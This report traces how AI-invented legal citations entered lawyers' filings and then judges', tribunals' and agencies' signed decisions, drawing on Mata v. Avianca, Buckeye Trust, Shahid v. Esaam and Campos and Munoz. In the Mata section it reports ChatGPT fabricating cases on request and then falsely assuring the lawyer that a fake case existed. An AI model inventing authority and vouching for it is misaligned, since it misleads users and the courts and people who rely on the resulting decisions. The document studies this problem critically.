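# How AI-invented law enters the decisions of courts, police and government agencies

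## How a citation gains official force, and who is expected to check it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent legal text that sometimes includes law that does not exist. They may cite a ruling that no court gave, quote a sentence that no statute contains, or cite a real rule for a claim it does not support. Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted such material to courts since 2023. Some of it has also entered orders that judges signed, papers that prosecutors filed and decisions that agencies sent out, where it carried the state's authority.

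The best-known record of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Nearly all concern filings by lawyers or litigants, with officials accounting for a small share.

### What makes a source binding

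A normative source is a text that binds or guides officials. A statute binds because a legislature enacted it, and a regulation binds because a statute gave an agency the power to make rules on that subject. A precedent is an earlier court ruling. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, a court must follow the rulings of the courts above it on the same point of law.

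Much other legal writing is only persuasive. A US trial judge may be convinced by another trial judge's opinion, a dissent (an outvoted judge's opinion) or an agency's page of frequently asked questions, and still decline to follow it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) includes this distinction in a five-part test: the source must exist, support the statement, apply to the place and the facts, be current, and have the rank the writer gives it.

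Officials need such sources in a way that private people do not. An agency that wants documents from a company must be able to cite the law that allows it to demand them. The US statute on administrative procedure, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Adjudication*, bars agencies from making or enforcing an investigative demand "except as authorized by law". A citation in an official paper therefore shows where the power comes from and where anyone can check it.

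American case citations are quite specific, normally giving the names of the parties, a volume and page or a database number, the court and the date. In 2024 a lawyer in Kansas cited "Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co., No. 19-CV-00262-JPM, 2020 WL 1882334". Charlotin reproduces the judge's account of trying to find the case. The number brought up nothing on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and the court's own filing system had no suit between a Hogan and Allstate. Docket numbers in that district have at least four digits after the case type, not counting leading zeros, but this one had only three. No judge there had the initials JPM.

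A language model can produce a citation like that when no such case exists. It writes by choosing likely next pieces of text, and citations follow a rigid pattern that recurs throughout its training data: two surnames, a volume, a page and a year. The model doesn't consult legal sources as it writes unless the developer has added retrieval, which finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance also encourage fabrication.

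### Fabricated, misquoted, misrepresented

An imaginary town has a Parking Act with twenty sections. Section 12 lets the council tow a car "left on a public road for more than 72 hours". A council officer asks a chatbot to write a towing notice.

If the notice relies on section 31, it cites fabricated authority, because the Act has no section 31. If it quotes section 12 as letting the council tow "at once and without warning", it also cites fabricated authority, because the real section 12 does not contain those words, though Charlotin lists false quotations separately. If it quotes section 12 word for word to justify towing a car from a private driveway, it misrepresents authority, because the section does not allow that tow.

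These errors take different amounts of work to find. A search shows that a cited section does not exist, and comparing a quotation with the source shows that it is false. To find a misrepresentation, someone has to read the source and understand how it applies. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days could therefore cite a real rule and quote it correctly but still give this person the wrong deadline.

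Some incorrect citations contain real details. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania filing that cited a state ruling called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number. The number was real, but it belonged to a federal case from New York with different parties. A hurried checker might have stopped after seeing that the number led to a real case.

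Invented facts are a separate problem. The towing notice might claim that the car had stood in the road for five days when nobody had timed it. A single filing can contain both invented law and invented facts, as in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, a 2024 California case in which a lawyer cited a nonexistent ruling and quoted allegations that were not in the client's complaint. But a false fact usually affects only one dispute, and the parties have the evidence to disprove it. Law is supposed to be public and the same for everyone, so an official who adopts an invented rule may apply it to the next person too.

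### Who checks, and when

In a lawsuit, several people can catch a false citation before it affects anyone, but far fewer can when a government body acts without a hearing.

| Stage | Expected check in a lawsuit | Agency or police acting without a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Model output becomes a draft | The drafter looks up each source | The official who drafts has the same task |
| Filing | A supervising lawyer reviews the paper, then the opponent reads it | A superior may review it; no opponent reads it |
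| Signature on the decision | A law clerk and the judge check the sources | The office that wrote the decision also signs it |
| Official record | Either side can ask the court for a correction | The recipient can object, on suspecting an error |
| Enforcement | An appeal court can cancel the order | A court looks only if the recipient sues or appeals |
| Later reliance | The next lawyer or judge reads the cited source | The next official reads it before reusing the text |

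The drafter can check citations most easily, because they know which passages came from a model. But drafters' checks can fail, and so can supervision. In *Thomas v. Commissioner*, a 2024 US Tax Court case, a lawyer admitted not having reviewed a memorandum that a paralegal had prepared. Liu and colleagues observe that when the people who file a document do not verify it, the work falls to opponents, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it.

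Courts depend heavily on opposing lawyers to find and report errors, which is called the adversarial check. These lawyers have a motive to look for mistakes and a deadline for responding. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that they often do catch errors, and that judges sometimes find them themselves. The check weakens when the opponent has no lawyer or no reason to object.

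It also weakens when looking things up costs money. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' electronic record system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. The free alternative, CourtListener, has gaps. When Liu and colleagues used it to look up citations from real appeal briefs, they found no results for 132 correct ones, so a case missing from CourtListener may still be real. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and a tribunal there remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

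Judges and their clerks are the last people to read a citation before it becomes official, and they have little time to check it. In 2025 Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, complained of "scant resources to spare" for hunting down false citations. Judges also sometimes sign proposed orders, which are draft rulings written by one side's lawyer. A judge who signs one without looking up the sources makes the lawyer's citations part of the court's own ruling.

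An appeal can repair the damage, but it comes late and costs money. Appeal judges generally consider only errors that someone raised in time, so a party who kept quiet may lose the right to complain (forfeiture). If the court finds a serious error, it can vacate the lower court's order (cancel it) and remand the case (send it back for a new decision).

The imaginary towing notice goes through almost none of these checks. It passes from the officer, perhaps through a superior, to the owner of the car. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, can weaken the review inside the office. The owner is the first outsider to see "section 31", and may well pay the fee rather than look it up. When police apply for a warrant, a judge does review the application, but normally nobody is present to argue the other side.

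### The presumption of regularity

An owner who contests the notice also faces the presumption of regularity, under which an official act is treated as properly made until someone shows otherwise. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), which upheld the government's sale of seized enemy patents to a private foundation. The Court wrote, in a passage quoted by the legal affairs publication Lawfare, that without clear evidence to the contrary, "courts presume that [public officers] have properly discharged their official duties". ProPublica gives federal prosecutors, tax auditors and FBI agents as examples of such officers.

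The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) lists several good reasons for the habit: it keeps courts and agencies from being overwhelmed by lawsuits over small points of procedure, it respects the work of career staff, and it keeps judges out of politics. But it also makes challenges difficult, because challengers must bring clear evidence that something went wrong.

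In principle, the presumption that officials did their job does not protect invented law. It mostly concerns whether they followed procedure and gave their true reasons, while courts decide for themselves what a statute means. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Wilson v. United States* (1966) that a challenger may overcome the presumption by showing that an act rested on a misinterpretation of a statute. An act that rested on no statute ought to be an easier case. But someone has to check the citation first, and the presumption gives everyone else less reason to do so. It is hard to know how often citations go unchecked, because people don't complain about a citation they never looked up.

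American judges have lately become less trusting of the government, for reasons that have little to do with AI. By March 2026, Just Security, a legal affairs publication, had identified 90 cases in its tracking of how courts treat the presumption under the second Trump administration. Those disputes mainly concern whether the government told the truth about facts and motives.

### What Charlotin's database counts

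Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on AI errors in law. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. The database counts a decision that ends in a warning the same as one that ends in a fine.

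Each row records the court, date, tool, type of error, outcome and "Party Using AI". The last field is usually "Lawyer" or "Pro Se Litigant", the American term for a person without a lawyer. Other entries appear occasionally, such as "Arbitrator" for one international arbitration and "Lawyer, Judge" for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal of 28 May 2026.

The number of recorded cases has grown about twentyfold in eighteen months. Willison (2025) found 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. Bloomberg Government reported 712 that December, and Charlotin had counted 1,522 by the end of May 2026. By October 2026 the figure was 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year, according to Demir. In 933 of these cases, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support, so checking only whether a source exists would miss much of the problem.

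The number of new cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the counts for recent quarters will probably rise somewhat as more decisions are added. More than 200 decisions from before 2026 seem to have reached the database late, since Demir's figures imply 939 cases from that period and Bloomberg Government reported 712 at the end of 2025.

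Nobody has published a reliable count of the officials in Charlotin's database. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders that has since been updated, cites a tracker with 1,345 incidents in April 2026, in line with Charlotin's total at the time. It attributes 803 to people without lawyers, 509 to attorneys and 16, a little over one percent, to judges. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, went through the 1,492 American rows in October 2026 and found 885 for people without lawyers and 587 that named a lawyer. About 20 named neither and covered judges, prosecutors, expert witnesses and others. The 587 include government lawyers, so prosecutors cannot be counted from the party label alone.

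The entries also cover only the errors that came to light. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that a case becomes visible only when someone gets caught and the court reports it.

A Canadian count of 249 cases discussed in National Magazine also leaves out any false citation that the judge and both parties missed.

AI is also not always the proven cause. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls that a judgment call. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 American rows that name a lawyer list the tool as "Implied" and 145 list it as "Unidentified". In one Spanish entry from 2024, a lawyer cited nineteen nonexistent Constitutional Court judgments and blamed a database error. The court reprimanded the lawyer without deciding where the false judgments came from, because the duty to verify them was the same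 whatever their source.

The database covers the United States best, where court records are easier to get. It also includes bodies outside the ordinary courts, such as Calgary's property assessment board and Canada's trademark office, but these also hear disputes and publish their reasons. A tax demand or police decision based on invented law will normally appear in the database only if the person affected contests it and someone then records the error.

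## 2023–2024: The first invented cases in filings, legal databases and rulings

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court, introduced most lawyers and judges to invented precedents. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. To save the claim, his lawyers needed precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's two-year deadline.

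### Mata v. Avianca

The lawyer who did the research, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the prompts. Schwartz first told the chatbot to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy" ("tolled" means paused). It produced general statements in his favour but no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and the chatbot "complied by making them up". He did not ask in any of these prompts whether a court had actually ruled that way.

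Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, on 15 March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. Castel also searched for the cases, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to file copies.

ChatGPT had written the excerpts that LoDuca filed in April. By then Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeal court that had supposedly decided it. According to Castel's *Order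 to Show Cause* (2023), dated 4 May, the clerk replied that the court had had no party named Varghese since at least 2010. The lawyers admitted three weeks later that ChatGPT had produced the cases.

The fake opinions looked real at a glance. *Varghese* listed three real appeal judges, though one of them sat on a different court, and it had the docket number of another case. But its text made little sense. It began with a claim over one man's death, then described a different man whom an airline had refused to let board in Bangkok. Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

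Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith heavily on what they did after Avianca's warning. If they had owned up in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

Castel listed the harms of fake opinions: they waste the time of opponents and courts, deprive clients of real arguments, damage the reputation of the judges named, and breed cynicism about the law. He also worried that someone might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real. He did not list the danger that a court would adopt a fake opinion as law, and there was little danger of that in *Mata* because the airline's lawyers looked up the cases. But he did give an example of how easily the fake cases could spread. The lawyers defending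 Schwartz and his firm included three of the cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught and corrected the mistake.

### *Varghese* in the legal databases

Castel attached *Varghese* as an appendix to his opinion of 22 June 2023, watermarked with a warning not to cite or quote it as legal authority. A librarian spent that night refreshing Westlaw and its main rival, Lexis. According to the librarian's account, from UNC Law Library, both databases added the full text of the fake decision along with the real one and turned the fake decision's citations into links.

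Most of those citations were worthless. Castel had found six that did not exist as cited, and six more that led to real cases which lacked the quoted words or had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. Several of the invented ones used the volume and page numbers of real, unrelated decisions. Within a few days the companies removed the text, added disclaimers and put the appendix back as an image, which people can read but software cannot easily search or link.

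The databases' software probably takes in whatever a court publishes and links anything formatted like a citation. The watermark, meant to warn human readers, apparently made no difference to that process. For those few days, a search for rulings on airline bankruptcies could have turned up passages of *Varghese* inside a genuine federal opinion. The text was included because it came from a court, without anyone judging it to be good law. This fake was easy to catch because the judge had labelled it and a librarian was watching for it, but there is no label when a judge unknowingly relies on an invented precedent.

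By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*. That was the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), which used it as a warning while disciplining a lawyer. Lexis counted 289 citations to *Mata* itself, and both databases now put notices on decisions that discuss suspected inventions. *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake case in the world, so its record is a poor guide to how far an obscure one might spread.

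### The Brazilian ruling of 2023

In *Mata*, the invented cases appeared only in one side's filings. The same year, Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the northern Brazilian state of Acre, signed a ruling that contained some. AFP's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reported that it attributed decisions to the Superior Court of Justice that the court had not made. That court has the last word on most questions of federal law in Brazil, so a false decision attributed to it carries a lot of weight. Rodrigues told investigators that a "trusted adviser" had written the text with help from AI. He called it a "mere mistake" and blamed overwork.

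The losing side's lawyer noticed and reported the ruling to the inspectorate of the regional federal courts, according to *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (Neri, 2023). The inspector, Néviton Guedes, wrote to all the region's federal judges and staff on 31 October 2023. In his letter, *Circular COGER 33/2023* (Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região, 2023), he described how an AI tool used to help draft a judicial act had returned nonexistent precedents, but he did not name the judge or the case. Guedes advised against searching for precedents with open AI tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies had not approved, and reminded judges that they remain responsible for what they sign.

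In mid-November the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, confirmed that it was investigating. It believed the case was the first of its kind in the country, and gave Rodrigues 15 days to explain further. It is unclear how the inquiry ended or what happened to the ruling.

AFP noted that Brazil had no law on judges' use of AI. But a 2020 council resolution, which the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região cites in its circular, already required the responsible judge to supervise any AI system that helped draft a decision. The judge in Acre was therefore supposed to review the adviser's draft, but signed it with the false precedents in it.

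Fábio de Oliveira Ribeiro petitioned the council to stop judges from using ChatGPT in their procedural acts. Schoucair (2023) considered the request in February 2023 in *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000*. The council rejected it in June 2024, and Schoucair (2024), in the later decision under the same title, pointed to a working group that the council had already set up. Itabira Online reported that the rules the council adopted in February 2025 allow AI to draft rulings if a judge checks and revises them.

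### Buckeye Trust

A year after the Brazilian inquiry began, an Indian tax tribunal cited invented precedents to support a ruling about a family trust called Buckeye. A businessman, Anand Nadathur, had put assets worth 6.69 billion rupees (then about $78 million) into the trust. The tax officer accepted the trust's return, which declared no income, but in March 2024 a more senior official, the principal commissioner, cancelled that assessment and ordered a new one. Indian law taxes property that someone receives for nothing, with an exception for trusts that benefit only the giver's relatives, but Buckeye's deed allowed the trustee to add outsiders.

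The trust appealed to the Bengaluru bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal. It argued, among other things, that nearly all the assets were interests in partnerships, which the law's definition of "property" does not mention. The definition does mention "shares and securities", and on 30 December 2024 the tribunal ruled that a partnership interest is a kind of share. Prakash Chand Yadav wrote the order, and the tribunal's vice president, Prashant Maharishi, also signed it. In *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2*, Yadav (2024) listed four precedents on the point and concluded that these "judicial views clearly provide" the answer.

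Three of the four were fabricated. Mint's *ChatGPT hallucinations*, a report from February 2025, describes the Indian newspaper's search for each of them:

| Precedent cited | What Mint found |
|---|---|
| *K. Rukmani Ammal v. K. Balakrishnan*, Madras High Court | No record |
| *S. Gurunarayana v. S. Narasimhulu*, Supreme Court | No record |
| *Sudhir Gopi v. Usha Gopi*, Supreme Court | The citation leads to an unrelated case, *K. Subba Rao v. State of Telangana* |
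| *CIT v. Raman Chettiar*, Supreme Court | A real case about a family's failure to file a tax return |

The last authority exists but was misrepresented, although press reports, including *Did Hallucinating AI Mess With a Tax Tribunal Order?* (Singh, 2025), described all four as nonexistent.

Nobody has established who used the chatbot. An anonymous source told Mint that the tax department's representative had found the cases with ChatGPT and that the bench had copied them from the department's papers. Mint could not confirm this, and noted that tribunal members often add precedents themselves. There is a little evidence in the order that the bench added these. The summary of the department's argument includes no precedents, and the four cases appear only in the bench's own findings. Those findings also include a table comparing shares with securities that reads very much like chatbot output,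 including the example "I bought 100 shares of Apple stock." But judges' summaries leave things out, and the bench could have copied all of this from someone else's papers.

Nobody seems to have read the final version closely, whoever produced it. One paragraph still ends with a drafting note, "this para will go at last".

The tribunal withdrew the order eight days later. In its notice, reproduced in the digest *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT* on a legal website, it explained only that the bench had found "inadvertent errors" on its own reading. It did not mention AI or the four cases, and Mint could not confirm that the cases were the reason for the withdrawal. The digest resembles the *Varghese* episode in a small way, because it prints the withdrawal first but then summarises the withdrawn ruling at length, including the holding that a partnership interest is a share.

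Dhankar (2025) argued in *Phantom Precedents* that the tribunal may correct an obvious mistake in its own order but may not cancel the whole order and hear the case again, and cited a Supreme Court decision to that effect. If so, the tribunal exceeded its powers by withdrawing the order. A narrower correction would have been awkward, though, because deleting the four cases would have left the conclusion with much less support.

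Then Yadav wanted to hear the case again. The trust asked the tribunal's president to move it and also went to the Karnataka High Court, which halted the proceedings on 19 August 2025. The High Court remarked that the withdrawn order "prima facie indicates that it is Artificial intelligence driven". The president assigned a different bench, and in *Buckeye Trust vs Registrar*, Nagaprasanna (2025) closed the petition that September as no longer necessary.

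The new bench dismissed the trust's appeal again on 12 February 2026, this time without citing the four invented cases. Dubey (2026), in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2*, held that the commissioner could reopen the assessment because the first tax officer had never looked into whether the assets were taxable. The bench did not decide whether a partnership interest is a share, and left the trust free to argue the merits in the new assessment. The invented cases did not change who won the appeal, but because of them the trust lost more than a year and had to go to the High Court. For eight days, an official ruling on a disputed question of tax law relied on precedents that did not exist.

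### Publicity, sanctions and opponents

In 2023, people had good reason to think the problem would stay small. Opposing lawyers had quickly caught the fake cases in *Mata*, news outlets around the world had reported the story, and Castel thought a $5,000 penalty would deter both the two lawyers involved and others. He cited the "significant publicity" as one reason to think the two would not do it again.

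Publicity about invented cases alerted judges more than the people who might cite them. Lewis Silkin's *Using an AI for legal research harbours risk of hallucinations* (2024) describes a British taxpayer who cited invented tribunal decisions in an appeal. She had help from someone in a solicitor's office and did not know that the cases were fake. The tribunal found that they did not exist and quoted with approval the remarks in *Mata* on the harm fake citations cause. She lost the appeal for other reasons. In India, chartered accountants told Mint in early 2025 that using ChatGPT to prepare arguments had become common.

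The sanctions do not seem to have stopped the growth in cases. Charlotin's database held 116 in May 2025. A year later, according to UNC Law Library, Lexis had warning notices on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The penalties may still have deterred some people, since far more were using chatbots by then. But the rule Castel used to impose his penalty applies only to lawyers and parties who present papers to a court, not to a judge who signs a ruling that relies on invented cases.

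Opponents were the most reliable of the three safeguards, but how much they helped depended on when they first saw the citation. Avianca's lawyers saw the invented cases before the judge had decided anything. In Brazil the losing lawyer found the false precedents only after the ruling was out. In *Buckeye Trust*, if Mint's source is right, the trust's lawyers had a chance to check the department's cases and failed to notice the fakes, and Dhankar asks whether a lawyer who lets a fake precedent pass has neglected a duty. If the bench instead added the cases itself after the hearing, neither side could have objected until the order was signed. In July 2026, OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* reported that India's highest court had set aside tribunal rulings that relied on invented cases.

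## 2024–2026: Invented cases that passed from a party's papers into signed orders

In *Buckeye Trust*, nobody established whether the tribunal had copied its invented precedents from one side's papers. The source is easier to trace in several American cases from the same period. In each, a judge either copied a passage from a lawyer's brief or signed an order that one side's lawyer had apparently written.

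### Orders drafted by a party

American judges have long asked lawyers to write orders for them. *The Adoption of Proposed Orders Verbatim*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, calls the practice "ubiquitous" and traces complaints about it to a 1910 case.

Under the California Rules of Court, a party may draft the order that a judge signs. In family cases, *Rule 5.125. Preparation, service, and submission of order after hearing* (2026) allows the judge to write up the decision or order one of the parties to do it. For motions in other civil cases, *Rule 3.1312. Preparation and submission of proposed order* normally requires the winning side to draft the order. The winner has five days to send the draft to the loser, who then has five days to approve it or give reasons for objecting.

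A busy judge can announce a decision at the end of a hearing, leave a lawyer who was in the room to write it up, and move on to the next case. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, interviewed John Browning, a retired Texas appeal judge who now teaches law and who expected more judges with heavy caseloads to sign drafts that contain invented cases. Peter Henderson, who runs a Princeton research group on AI and law, thought this would happen most in crowded courts where the two sides contest less.

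The procedure mainly checks whether the draft matches what the judge decided. If the judge mentioned an invented case at the hearing, a draft that repeats it passes that check. The rules on proposed orders include no separate step for verifying citations.

Long before ChatGPT, some judges signed parties' draft orders with little indication that they had read them. *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) examined how judges in Harris County, Texas, had handled challenges by death row prisoners since 1995. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the judges had adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word in 96% of 191 contested proceedings. According to the Innocence Project, they did not even change the document's heading in 167 of them. Harris County had a reputation for this, so the figures are a poor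 guide to other courts.

Appeal courts mostly tolerate the practice. Carlton Fields lists what they consider when someone complains, including whether the judge had reached a decision before asking for the draft, whether the losing side had a chance to object and whether the judge edited the text. None of the listed factors directly concerns whether the cited cases exist.

Careless signing can still be enough for a reversal. In *King v. King*, a 2023 Florida case summarised by the research service Midpage, a judge signed one side's draft one business day after receiving it. The judge left in typographical errors and contradictory paragraphs, and nothing showed that the other side had a chance to see the draft before the judge signed it. The appeal court reversed because the judge did not appear to have made an independent decision.

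### Shahid v. Esaam

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her before publishing the notice. If she was right, the court might never have had power over her.

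Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request to reopen the divorce and cited seven cases. None of them appears to exist, according to the appeal ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). Two of the seven then appeared in the trial court's order denying the request, and they were apparently the only cases in it. The order named Lynch as the person who had prepared it.

Watkins suspected that AI had produced the citations but could only speculate. His court corrects legal errors and does not take evidence, so he made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the two cases into the order.

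Shahid told the appeal court that both cases were fictitious. Lynch did not respond to the point. Her brief cited 15 cases, seven of them fictitious and four real but irrelevant. She relied on one of the fictitious cases to ask for legal fees. The court fined her $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

Esaam's one serious argument was that Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, the presumption of regularity normally protects a trial judge's ruling. Watkins held that she had overcome the presumption by pointing out that neither case existed. The order was defective on its face, and he could not meaningfully review a decision that relied on nonexistent cases. He vacated it and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. He did not decide whether Esaam had searched hard enough.

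The ruling came out on 30 June 2025. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that probably hundreds of American filings had contained invented citations, but that he had never before seen a court note that a judge had included one. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, in August, only four of the nearly 250 cases in Charlotin's database involved judicial rulings.

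A year later, Georgia's appeal judges faced the problem again in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, in which Black former school principals had sued their district for race discrimination. The principals' lawyer drafted an order that the trial judge signed. It contained at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others and ignored binding Georgia precedent (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). The appeal judges found it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted the order and "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors. They overturned the order and held the district immune from some of the claims (Elletson, 2026, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*).

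### Campos and Munoz

The California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), usually called *Campos and Munoz*, gives the most detailed record of how an invented case entered an order. It concerns a dispute over a dog and traces the invented case from a Reddit article to the appeal court itself.

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres asked the family court in San Diego for shared custody of Kyra, a pet who lived with Munoz. California law lets judges make orders about a couple's pets, but Mixon (2026) points out in *Citation Laundering* that what they should take into account is unsettled. An invented precedent on pet custody could therefore fill a real gap in the law. James Mixon, a managing attorney in another district of the same appeal court, was writing in a personal capacity.

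A paralegal friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about custody battles over pets, written by a blogger and animal rescuer who went by Sassafras Patterdale. The article described *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision that required courts to consider the parties' emotional well-being and stability in custody cases. No such decision exists, and the volume and page number given for it belong to a criminal case. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, a lawyer who was representing her for free, heard the article read aloud at a family dinner.

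Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer to refuse shared custody. She cited *Twigg* and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a husband too ill to work. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration she filed with the court. Torres's side filed a reply that disputed her account of events but did not mention that *Twigg* was not a real case.

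The hearing took place on 19 September 2024 before a commissioner, a court official whom both sides had accepted as a temporary judge. Nobody made a transcript, so it is unclear whether anyone mentioned the two cases aloud. Bonar later said she could not remember. The commissioner denied Torres's request and told Torres's lawyer to write the order denying it.

In the draft, the court "notes" *Twigg* and *Teegarden* and finds that further contact between the former partners would be bad for their mental stability. It also finds that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra after a year without visits. Munoz's declaration had cited only *Twigg*, so Torres's lawyer probably took *Teegarden* from Bonar's letter or from the hearing. The commissioner approved the draft as matching the oral ruling and signed it. The commissioner had become a judge by the time of the appeal decision, according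 to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

Torres appealed but did not file an opening brief, and the appeal court dismissed the case in August 2025. When Torres asked the court to revive it, Bonar cited both invented cases to argue that the appeal raised nothing new. The court refused, though its later opinion does not connect the refusal with the fake cases. Torres's side did not report that *Twigg* and *Teegarden* were "invented case law" until he tried again, about a year after the hearing.

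Bonar insisted that both were "valid, published precedents" and accused Torres's lawyer of incompetence. She gave two more citations for *Twigg*, dated it 5 July 1984 and said the Supreme Court had reversed a lower court for neglecting mental health. All of this was false too. For *Teegarden*, she blamed the earlier, invented citation on a typing error and switched to the genuine 1986 case, but misrepresented that ruling by claiming it stressed emotional well-being.

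By the end, *Twigg* had gained a good deal since the Reddit article:

| Document | What its writer added about *Twigg* |
|---|---|
| Reddit article | The name, year, volume and page, and a holding on custody |
| Munoz's declaration | The claim that this precedent "applies to pet custody" |
| Signed order | A rule that courts must consider the parties' stability in pet cases, with an official signature |
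| Bonar's first paper on appeal | The claim that the question "isn't new" |
| Bonar's second paper on appeal | Two more citations, a date and an outcome |

The supposed rule in *Twigg* also changed. In the article, the case was about custody in general. Munoz argued that it also covered pets. In the order, Torres's lawyer presented it as a case about pets, as though a court had already accepted Munoz's argument.

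When the appeal court told Bonar to send a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter, she admitted that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed that "the citations had already been vetted" because Munoz's declaration and the signed order were part of the trial court's official record.

AI's role is only partly known. The court described the 1995 *Teegarden* as "apparently generated by AI". Bonar acknowledged that she had no paid subscription to a legal research service and used online tools, including AI, instead. She conceded that the extra details about *Twigg* "may have" come from AI, but could not remember. The court made no finding on how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article, and there is no evidence on whether a chatbot invented it.

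The judges had "no difficulty" deciding that the commissioner had made an error in the order. The law on pets gives a judge discretion to choose between several acceptable results, but the choice must rest on sound legal principles. A judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases abuses that discretion. The judges accepted that the commissioner might have reached the same result on real law. But the invented cases might also have affected how much weight the commissioner gave to the parties' stability.

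Torres still lost. His lawyer had drafted the order without checking the citations and had not objected before the commissioner signed it, so the court held that Torres had forfeited the complaint. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined because that would have excused the lawyer's breach of duty. They also refused to rule on how courts should decide pet custody cases, because they had no transcript.

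They ordered Bonar to pay $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. Recent penalties for similar conduct had been $1,500 and $1,750. Hers was higher because she kept defending *Twigg* after the warning and never fully explained the additional false details.

### Citation laundering

Mixon calls what happened to *Twigg* "citation laundering". The case might have looked doubtful in a Reddit post, but once it had appeared in a declaration and a signed order, the next reader assumed that the court or the other side had checked it.

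Mixon compares this with a rule of property law, under which a buyer who relies in good faith on the public record can sometimes keep what they bought even if the seller's title was flawed. Citations have no such rule, and Mixon thinks they should not. A lawyer who cites a case personally vouches for it, no matter how many official documents it has already appeared in.

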